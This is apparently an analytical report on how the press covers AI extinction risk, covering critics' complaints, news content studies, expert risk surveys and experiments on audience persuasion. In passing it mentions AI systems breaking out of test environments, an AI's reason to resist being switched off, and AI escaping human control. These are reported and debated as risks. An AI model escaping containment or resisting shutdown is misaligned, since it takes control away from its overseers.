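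Ozy Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, appeared in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Torres and Gebru liken the movement to a religion because its members look to it for meaning and hope. Brennan answers that atheists have sought both in improving the world since at least the 1930s, and that this is "not especially sinister". Brennan also thinks Torres reads too much into the movement's taste for wild thought experiments. A reader commenting on a LessWrong copy of Torres's *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym* objected to the statement that people's dislike of the label "doesn't change the fact that they are" TESCREALists, writing that one could say that "about literally any slur".

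The narrower complaint still stands despite these replies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he is apparently great friends with cosmists, though he has never met one. But in November 2024 he wrote, in a passage Weiss-Blatt quotes, that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. People who hear Yudkowsky criticise those companies would understand the dispute better if they knew that both sides learned the argument in the same place. A presenter could also say in one sentence that Kokotajlo's organisation gets most of its money from a fund linked to an Anthropic investor. NPR disclosed its own funding from Anthropic in about that much space.

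Reporters can describe these connections without adopting the acronym. An audience learns very little about one guest's beliefs from a label for seven philosophies, and reporters can ask the guest directly. The movement also doesn't account for everyone who makes the extinction argument. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, made their careers in ordinary academic research and came to the argument late. Hanna explains their position by saying they "have really gotten lost in the sauce", which describes their opinion but doesn't refute it.

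### Guesswork and what it costs

Weiss-Blatt also objects to the predictions, complaining that the press offers two futures, one in which AI saves everyone and one in which it kills everyone, and neglects the range between them. The press has a strong incentive to cover these extremes. A Guardian writer reported in 2023 that his article on the worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases.

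Some of the experts behind the headlines were less alarmed than readers might have supposed. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, guessed that most signatories of that year's extinction statement thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed the statement, agreed with them. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) explained that he had read it as a request to spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". Newspapers that took his signature as a warning of imminent extinction misread him, though by signing he had given them good reason to.

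Technical sceptics doubt the argument itself. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long said that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence and that an intelligent machine needn't want to dominate anyone. O'Sullivan called the claim that AI threatens human existence "totally nuts". His remark and the guess about a missing scientific advance both date from 2023. AI systems have since become far more capable, and some have broken out of their test environments, so the "a way off" claim needs a new defence, though LeCun's point about motives doesn't depend on the date.

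The Daily Wire complains that nobody has shown how AI would get from hacking a website to killing everyone. It says most critical infrastructure is kept off the internet so that hackers can't reach it. This is a good question for a guest, and too few interviewers asked Coxon anything like it. But in *AI 2027*, governments let the AI in, so it doesn't need to break in. The site also objects that companies want their customers alive, but the fear is that companies will lose control by accident. Despite its suspicion, the article says that people should take the concerns seriously.

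Ball adds that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong. The commentator Andrew Doyle, who is more inclined to listen to the warnings, recalls an ecology professor who said there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. A poor record is a reason for doubt, but nobody would be around to record a correct forecast of extinction. Past failures show that people who predict the end are often overconfident, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a particular new machine is safe.

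The claim that alarm harms innovation assumes that delaying AI can also harm people. If AI would have helped find a medicine five years sooner, the patients who died in the meantime don't appear in stories about AI risk. Weiss-Blatt lists measures that people worried about extinction have proposed, including surveilling computers, shutting down open-source models and banning private commercial development. She presents these as suggestions, so they show what some campaigners want, not what harm the coverage has done. Her article doesn't name an invention that the alarm has delayed.

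People who don't believe in superintelligence do not always defend the industry. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls for intervention against the leading companies. He says his "last straw" was Anthropic employees who seemed willing to risk catastrophe for their vision. He would let AI research continue but thinks these companies are too strange to behave reasonably.

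### Short on answers

Several writers blamed the press more than the companies for what happened in September. In France, Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, called the week after Coxon's posts a failure of journalism that delighted the industry. Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, thought reporters were wasting time on science fiction while AI was hurting people. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) told readers not to fall for a threat that misdirects opposition and regulation. The Daily Wire noted that the Wall Street Journal's exclusive didn't mention until its tenth paragraph how recently Coxon had joined Anthropic.

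Bode, the angriest of the critics, accused reporters of repeating a claim for which Coxon had given no evidence, and of treating him as a brave rebel when he had already made a small fortune. He also saw a commercial motive, because doomsday stories bring clicks without requiring an outlet to confront anyone powerful. Some of this is fair, since Coxon offered little besides testimony. But Bode also said Coxon's main fear was that software had become sentient and was thinking about killing everyone, when Coxon had told interviewers that he was worried about future systems, not current ones. Bode also complained that nobody asked Coxon who he had voted for, though Coxon is British and may not have had a vote.

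Jarvis blames the vocabulary. Politico's headline about the midterms called the people who had campaigned against the companies "AI doomers". Jarvis reserves that term for company insiders who say their technology could doom humanity and who want control of it. He says words such as "safety" and "regulation" also mean different things to different people. A voter who hears an executive promise safety may think of children using chatbots, while the executive is thinking of a superintelligence that obeys orders.

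Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of the debate "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". This is perhaps the hardest complaint for editors to address. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. A reader who learns this knows who is on each side but has no way to choose between them. Disclosing everyone's investments and philosophical ties wouldn't help much either. The reader would still need to know which step of the argument the two sides dispute and what evidence would change their minds, and few reports in September explained this.

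By December the complaint was again that warnings didn't say what to do. Jennifer O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, found it weird that the people giving warnings never name a project to shut down or a person to punish, much as Forlini had complained of Coxon. "Never" is too strong, since MIRI would shut down every frontier project. In the latest warning O'Connell had in mind, technology companies even gave precise instructions, urging everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

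### What the critics should expect to find

Researchers could test each complaint by studying news stories or audiences. The charge that the warnings make AI products look more impressive has its own row because it could be true even if the warnings distract nobody.

| Criticism | If it is right, coverage should show | If it is right, audiences should show |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction talk hides present harms | Fewer stories about bias, jobs or data centres when extinction is in the news | Less concern about those harms, or less support for rules on them, after hearing a warning |
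| Warnings flatter the product | Company staff often giving the warnings, with little checking of what their systems can do | A higher opinion of AI's abilities, and more willingness to buy it or invest in it |
| Reporters hide a movement | Frequent quotation of its members, seldom with their beliefs or funders | Less trust in the same warning once people learn who is behind it |
| The predictions are guesswork that harms innovation | Extinction presented without a mechanism, a time frame or a sceptic | Exaggerated ideas of how likely experts think extinction is, and opposition to useful AI as well as dangerous AI |

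## Who gets quoted and invited, and what gets covered

Researchers can check several of the critics' complaints by counting. Weiss-Blatt wrote in Freethink that the public is getting "the science-fiction version of the AI story", and quoted Nick Diakopoulos, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, on the "Hollywood-ification" of people's understanding of AI. Diakopoulos has since helped with some of the largest counts, and science fiction turns out to be a small part of what newspapers print.

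### How to count coverage

Researchers doing a content analysis first choose outlets, dates and search words. They define what they want to count, such as "mentions a risk of extinction" or "quotes someone from an AI company", and at least two people label the same articles separately. If their labels often differ, the definitions are too vague. The usual measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when the labels always match and about 0 when they match no more often than by chance. In the largest studies, a language model labels most of the articles, and the researchers compare a sample of its labels with human ones.

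A count can't show whether readers noticed a story or believed it, and it usually gives a front-page interview with Hinton the same weight as a paragraph at the end of a business report. Most of these studies cover only written news, often just the free articles, so they miss the podcasts and videos that give the extinction argument the most time. All the coverage they examined dates from before September 2026, so they can't be used to test critics' claims about the reporting on Coxon.

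### Extinction as a share of the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the broadest of these counts in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024 for 41 terms related to AI. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could download only 42,853 articles, about a quarter of the ones they wanted. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that reported at least one harm or risk, and to sort the harms into categories.

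| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or sexual material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

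The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms. About one harm story in fourteen raised an existential risk, which is less than 3% of all the AI articles the researchers downloaded. Discrimination appeared in 13% of the harm stories and privacy in nearly 14%, each almost twice the share for existential risk. Critics who say that talk of extinction hides present harms have a stronger case on the environment, which got about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. Data centres were not yet the election issue they became in 2026.

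These percentages are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms and agreed almost perfectly (an alpha of 0.97), but the model's labels matched theirs much less closely. The researchers dropped half of their twelve categories because the model missed too many cases, and in some of the remaining categories more than a third of its labels differed from theirs. Many of the differing labels were reasonable alternatives, and the researchers judged about 15% of all the model's labels to be plainly wrong. Even so, extinction would rival jobs or politics only if the model had missed most of the extinction stories.

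Stories about extinction could still displace other stories in the weeks when the topic is in the news, even if they make up a small share over three years. Testing for this kind of distraction would require following the same outlets through a month such as May 2023 to see whether stories about discrimination became rarer as stories about extinction became more common. Allaham and colleagues report only totals for the whole period, which can't show this.

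They did find a political difference, with existential risk appearing in 9.1% of harm stories in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones, but the gap is modest given the errors in labelling. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a second study by the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos), looks more closely at American politics. It covers 12,385 harm stories from six countries, 7,893 of them from American outlets. It uses the same news database and dates as the first study, so it can't independently confirm those findings.

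The second study puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that also covers chatbot mistakes. The category appeared in 20% of the American stories, a figure that greatly overstates the share about extinction. Within it, right-leaning outlets concentrated on the possibility of AI annihilating humankind or escaping control, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on weak safeguards in existing products. Discrimination and toxic content came up more often on the right (36% of stories, against 25% on the left), but the victims in those stories were often conservatives whom chatbots had supposedly treated unfairly. In left-leaning outlets, the victims included Black Americans whom facial recognition had misidentified.

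More recent figures come from CARMA, a company that monitors the media for public relations departments. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles published by 500 leading outlets worldwide between January and June 2026. She tracked sixteen recurring storylines, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control". Neither was among the four most common, which were that AI makes workers more productive, that it needs rules, that it can be a trusted partner and that countries are racing to build it. Loss of human oversight was the leading risk in her 2025 figures, but cybercrime and misinformation overtook it in 2026. Oversight is a much wider subject than extinction, so even the 2025 result doesn't mean that extinction dominated the news.

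The pictures in German print stories about AI aren't mostly science fiction either. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 images from AI articles that six publications ran in 2019, 2022 and 2023. People were the main subject more often than robots were.

### Is the press selling AI or warning about it?

Studies seem to disagree about the tone of AI news. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies, most of which described coverage as positive and focused on the economy, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. But Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found more disappointment than hype in three American newspapers. João Magalhães and Rik Smit also reject the idea that journalists simply hyped AI, in a study summarised in the University of Manchester's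 *Less hype, more drama*. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, found that North American stories were unusually cautious.

| Researchers | Material | Dates of the coverage | What they looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brause and colleagues | 30 earlier studies | Mostly before ChatGPT | Tone and framing |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles from the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal | July 2021 to June 2022 | Benefits and costs, grand promises, disappointment |
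| Magalhães and Smit | The New York Times, De Volkskrant (Netherlands) and Folha de S.Paulo (Brazil) | June 2020 to September 2023 | Recurring ideas about AI's future |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 articles on AI and 4,000 others, from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East | January 2022 to September 2024 | The moral of each story |

Part of the disagreement is about the word "hype". In everyday speech it can include exaggerated doom, but Vicsek and colleagues use it only for extravagantly positive promises combined with a rise in coverage. By their definition, a calm report that a hospital's new software works well is positive but not hype. Hundreds of such reports in a newspaper would be consistent with both their findings and those of Brause and colleagues. The sample Vicsek and colleagues studied was slightly positive, with benefits dominating in 46% of articles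 and costs in 37%.

The findings also depend on which newspapers were sampled. Nearly half of the 208 articles came from the Wall Street Journal, which was by far the most favourable of the three. Without it, the balance reverses, and costs dominate in 46% of articles and benefits in 34%. People who read only the Post could therefore form a different impression of how the American press treats AI from those who read only the Journal.

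The period a study covers also explains much of what it finds. Vicsek and colleagues studied a year of coverage that ended five months before the launch of ChatGPT, when interest in AI had dipped. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, only a few articles raised a threat to humanity's existence, and just five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses. The study is useful for understanding the news before the extinction debate, but it doesn't cover the debate itself. Tone has also changed recently. CARMA rated 57% of AI coverage positive and 13% negative in 2025, while Sanchis rated 47% positive and 28% negative in the first half of 2026.

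Magalhães and Smit found that the three newspapers they studied all treated AI's arrival as unavoidable but its effects as uncertain, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. This partly supports critics who say the press dramatises AI, although finding a theme in three newspapers doesn't show how often it appears. Magalhães thinks journalists helped big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable and should have given more space to people who want to resist it. A campaigner who says the race will end in extinction and a salesman who says every firm must adopt AI can both leave readers thinking they have no choice.

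Only Piper and Pearman compared stories about AI with other news from the same outlets. In North America, about 33% of AI stories were negative, compared with 41% of stories on other subjects. In the other regions, 13 to 15% of AI stories were negative. North American stories were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to five points when the researchers compared stories with a similar tone.

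They conclude that most of the caution reflects the general negativity of North American news. That may overstate the case slightly. A story about a real danger is negative partly because of the danger, so adjusting for tone can hide some real concern about AI. The comparison with other subjects doesn't have this problem, and it is good evidence that newspapers don't single AI out for alarm.

### Whose voices appear in the news

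Industry sets much of the agenda. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study of eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets, found that nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the people or organisations used as sources came from industry, and about 17% were academics. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, also from the Reuters Institute, tracked the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States and found that a very small number of them got most of the media mentions.

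Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found a larger industry share in the New York Times, where 67% of the people quoted between January and March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society groups. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called company employees "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", which seems to treat industry as the natural place for experts. She doesn't report how many stories she read.

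The two studies counted different things in different countries, so they don't show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024. Companies do come first in every count. In the American sample from before ChatGPT, which was counted by article, 155 of the 208 articles cited somebody from a company, 134 cited an independent expert, 35 a politician or official, 32 a former company employee and eight an activist. Sanchis counted commentators in the first half of 2026, and found that 30% were chief executives, 25% other senior executives, 22% regulators and 14% academics. Her summary gives the chief executives' share as "almost half", but her chart contradicts this.

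Vicsek and colleagues found that an article's tone was related to its sources. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles whose only sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and in 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. Part of this gap must come from the choice of subject, because a successful product launch gives reporters both good news and an executive to quote. Still, about a fifth of the articles that quoted only people with a stake were mostly critical, because the reporters supplied the criticism themselves.

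The label a newsroom uses for a technology may affect whom it interviews. According to *AI hype in journalism*, reporters writing about automation relied mainly on government officials and administrators, but turned to technology executives once "AI" became the usual term. Newsrooms also have their own reasons to go along with the excitement. The Associated Press, for example, relabelled existing automation projects as AI, and news organisations use such labels to attract funding.

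These counts don't show that company staff give most of the extinction warnings, as critics who call the warnings marketing would expect. They record who spoke in stories about AI in general, where most executives were talking about productivity. Amodei is a partial exception. He had 4% of the coverage of AI leaders in 2025, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, and 17% in early 2026, behind only Musk and Altman. But Sanchis attributes much of Amodei's rise to Anthropic's disputes with the American government, not to his warnings about catastrophe. A better test would take only the articles that mention extinction and record who raised it. Testing Torres's complaint about a hidden movement would also require recording each speaker's funders and affiliations, since "academic" covers both Bostrom and his critics.

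### How a guest gets invited

A newspaper reporter can quote six people in one article, but a podcast host usually chooses one guest, so the choice matters much more. Several things besides the guest's knowledge influence that choice.

The simplest explanation for who gets invited is availability. A producer with a slot to fill by the evening needs someone who answers the phone, can talk for an hour and has done it before. A guest's first good interview therefore leads to others, which may help explain why the same few academics keep appearing in the press. Advocacy groups also employ people to arrange interviews, which a professor who thinks the danger is small has little reason to do.

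Publicity tours also bring guests to many shows in a short time. Yudkowsky and Soares had a book to promote in September 2025, and Kokotajlo had *AI 2027*. The shows got a new subject and a prepared guest, and the guests got an audience. Chief executives use podcasts in much the same way. Sanchis lists some who have discussed AI on them, including Sundar Pichai of Google and the heads of the drug company Amgen and the recruitment firm Adecco. The head of Adecco said that fears of an AI "jobpocalypse" were oversold. These guests are mostly optimists talking about business. A listener who follows business podcasts and one who follows *The Diary of a CEO* may come away with opposite ideas of what experts think about AI.

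A host can explain in a few words why the audience should listen to a famous guest or an insider, such as "He won the Turing Award" or "he has just resigned from Anthropic". A resignation also gives the host a dated event to report, which a researcher who has put the risk at about 2% for ten years doesn't offer. In the pre-ChatGPT sample, 56% of the articles that cited former employees focused on AI's downsides, against 30% of those that cited current company staff. People who leave a company over a disagreement are more likely to criticise it than people who stay, so a host who prefers former insiders will hear more criticism than the average insider would offer.

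Platforms reward whatever keeps people watching, which affects the choice of guest as well as the headline. "We will all die" and "this is nonsense" both make better titles than "probably not, but I'm worried", so a host can end up with confident guests from either extreme without believing in doom or wanting to frighten anyone.

No count of podcast guests by employer, gender or opinion is as well known as the newspaper studies. To make one, researchers could take the hundred most popular podcasts each month, add the main television interview programmes, and find every episode that discusses AI for at least ten minutes. Starting from episodes about extinction would leave out shows that cover AI without mentioning extinction. For each guest, the researchers would record current and former employers, gender and any financial stake. Two people who didn't know the guest's name would read the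 transcript and note whether the guest called extinction a serious risk, called it unlikely or gave no opinion, along with any p(doom) and its time limit.

Results should be reported both per appearance and per listener, because one interview with Bartlett may reach more people than twenty on small podcasts. The count might also show that choosing guests by opinion affects the balance of men and women. Hinton, Yudkowsky, Soares, Kokotajlo and Coxon are all men, whereas several of the best-known critics of extinction talk, including Bender, Gebru, Hanna and Whittaker, are women. Nine names are too few to be sure, but if the pattern holds more widely, a host who invites only people who warn of extinction will also invite few women.

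### Do the guests resemble other experts?

The usual benchmark is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In answer to one version of a question, 1,321 of the researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

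The median is the middle answer, and a few very high answers can pull the mean far above it. Five researchers who answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65% would produce these two figures. A journalist who writes that "researchers put the risk at 16%" is using an average that most researchers would consider too high. Even the median of 5% is a serious risk, since few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

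*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the survey's respondents, depending on how the question was asked, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A guest who says 10%, as Hinton does at the lower end of his range, is well within ordinary opinion among AI researchers, but Yudkowsky is not.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the figures of eleven well-known people, some of whom appear here with the survey's median for comparison.

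| Person or group | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| Median researcher in the 2023 survey | 5% |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% |

Ten of the eleven people are above the survey's median of 5%, and only LeCun is below it. In a random sample of researchers, about half would be at or below the median. This sample isn't random, because it draws on a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and because people who think the question is silly rarely offer a percentage. Hosts who look for guests with a p(doom) will get a similarly skewed selection. The exact order of the table means little, since p(doom) figures rarely refer to the same event and period.

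Yudkowsky and LeCun are both far from the typical researcher. LeCun's estimate of the chance of extinction is at least 500 times lower than the survey median, and Yudkowsky's is 90 percentage points higher. A debate between them might look balanced, but it would leave out the view closest to the middle of the survey, which is that extinction is unlikely but likely enough to worry about.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey and connected the subject to effective altruism's growing focus on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and that changing a question's wording can change the answers substantially. Researchers who expect AI to become very powerful could also be more worried about extinction, so this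 selection might well raise the figures. AI has improved enormously in the three years since the survey, which could have moved opinion in either direction.

Asking people to put a number on extinction may also make them take it more seriously than they otherwise would. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the centralisation of power with 24% and disinformation with 22%. AI escaping human control was not among the top five. These answers are compatible with the 2023 survey, since someone can see a 5% chance of extinction this century and still worry more about cyberattacks before 2030. But they suggest that a programme that asks AI experts only about extinction will miss what many of them consider urgent.

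Other forecasts cover more of the outcomes between utopia and extinction that Weiss-Blatt accuses the press of neglecting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Experts also expected losses from cybercrime in 2031 to be about 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Either risk could be the subject of an hour-long television programme.

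Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The people who knew the arguments best were also the most worried. The arguments may persuade those who study them, or worried people may be more likely to study them, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a host may reasonably invite someone who has worked on extinction risk for years instead of a typical researcher, as long as the audience learns that the guest's estimate is not typical.

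Forecasters without a special interest in AI safety have given an estimate close to the researchers' median. In March 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The Metaculus question, however, set a deadline and didn't ask about disempowerment.

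## Whether warnings change what audiences believe

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a paper by Nate Soares and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, is one of the few direct measurements of how a warning about AI affects the people who hear it. Kestin interviewed Soares on stage at Harvard on 11 March 2026, and they surveyed the audience before and after. Before the interview, the audience put the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity at about 50%, compared with 5% for the typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey.

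### An hour with Nate Soares

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, summarising the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

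About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. They took their main question from the survey of AI researchers but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore answer 80% and still think humanity will probably be fine. The researchers' question had no such condition, so part of the gap between 5% and 50% comes from the difference in the questions.

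The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and the other 54 gave the same answer twice.

The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. With 89 answers, the median is the 45th in order, which was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range afterwards. The median can't take any value between those two midpoints, so it can jump 20 points when only a few people cross the 60% line. The typical person in the room didn't change their answer, so the rise doesn't mean that the typical person became 20 points more worried.

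Most of the audience stayed where they were, while about a third became much more worried. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up and six moved down, so for the overall average to rise by more than six points, those 29 must have moved up by an average of more than 20 points.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
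|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The 89th person had heard nothing.) Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the objections, such as the one about language models. That could be right, but there were only ten experts, so 20% is two people, and their expertise was self-reported.

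Another problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. A person who has just heard a surprising and convincing argument may decide that they knew very little before, while an unimpressed person may feel that they had already heard it all. That would produce some of the pattern in the table even if real newcomers were no easier to persuade.

Newcomers also became more confident in their views. Confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale in the whole group, but by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and weren't just confused. But a good speaker with a weak case could also make an audience more confident. A critic could fairly call the extra confidence a drawback, since an hour is a short time to spend on a question that has divided computer scientists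 for years.

### How far to trust the Harvard result

Almost everyone in the room had chosen to attend a Wednesday evening talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before it began, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience was also older than one might expect at a Harvard event, with retired people outnumbering any single group of students. Because the survey covered willing listeners, it is more relevant to podcasts, which people also choose, than to the evening news.

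Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. Some may have left early because they disliked what they were hearing, so the matched group may over-represent people who enjoyed it.

Kestin and Soares did not survey a control group, such as people at another book talk that week or an audience that heard a sceptic. Without one, nobody can separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about extinction in a hall full of worried people. Social pressure may also have affected the answers, because even in an anonymous survey, people who have just applauded a speaker may not want to mark him down.

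Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of this. They also report that the data are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting account than under the null hypothesis. This calculation compares 29 moves up and six down with what a fair coin would produce. It is good evidence that upward moves were more likely than downward ones, but it doesn't show why.

Soares and Kestin wrote the paper about an event in which they both took part. Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book and runs the organisation that campaigns for the book's conclusion. Nothing suggests that they handled the data badly, and the paper's figures are consistent with one another. But they chose the question, when to ask it and the comparison figures. A researcher with nothing at stake might have added a control group and a follow-up in April to see how much of the change lasted.

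### Four texts for AI experts

A small experiment by Severin Field, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had a control group. Field gave each AI expert one of four short texts, chosen at random. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

Three of the texts were warnings. One was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarises the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's old essay, which is mostly about dangerous technologies other than AI. The third was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The control text was a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI that did not mention extinction.

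Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance and was about the same whichever text they had read. Russell's excerpt was rated the most plausible. Some readers were scathing. One complained that there was no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another that anyone with "a scientific brain" knows better than to extend a line on a graph.

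Field thinks the experts' views barely changed because they held settled and coherent worldviews, and perhaps because they were defensive. His data can't establish that. Of the 111 people who started the survey, 87 got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, only a large effect would have been detectable, so the survey could easily have missed a modest one like Harvard's.

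Experts were hard to persuade in both studies, but most of Field's weren't experts on AI risk. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, so many of them would count as newcomers by the Harvard survey's standard, and newcomers at Harvard were the easiest to persuade. The results probably differ because Field's readers spent less than five minutes on an emailed text, whereas Soares's listeners chose to come and hear him and stayed for an hour. Prior opinions probably matter too, since a machine-learning researcher who hasn't heard of instrumental convergence still has views about what neural networks can do, which most people at a public lecture don't.

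For the general public, the best evidence comes from much larger randomised experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that reading headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's concern about it. So warnings can change what people report believing, at least for a few minutes. Reading a headline is very different from listening to a three-hour podcast, though. Researchers could easily test a film by paying a thousand people to watch the AI in Context film on *AI 2027* and another thousand to watch something unrelated of the same length, then asking both groups the same questions that evening and a month later. Such an experiment could have settled part of the disagreement between Abramovitch and Dickens over whether minutes or views matter more.

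### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Psychologists were studying trust in speakers long before they studied AI. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under different names. For example, an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible carried J. Robert Oppenheimer's name for some students and that of *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, for others. Across all topics, articles under trusted names changed about three times as many opinions as those under distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had gone, and readers remembered some of the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

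If the same thing happens with AI, Hinton's Nobel Prize and Coxon's four months at Anthropic would matter most on the day of the interview. After a month, listeners would be left with whatever they had taken in of the argument, and they may not take in much from a five-minute television slot.

Another old experiment is relevant to warnings from insiders. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that courts should have less power, but he was very persuasive when he argued for more. People can be persuaded by a speaker they don't respect if he seems to be arguing against his own interests.

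AI executives are in a similar position if their warnings are against their interests, though critics deny that they are. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Yet in a poll for Politico two weeks earlier, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Many people must therefore think that AI executives are untrustworthy but also frightened, which is roughly what one would expect from the example of the criminal who wanted stronger courts. It doesn't follow that the executives persuaded them, since someone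 who already feared AI would also be inclined to think the warnings sincere.

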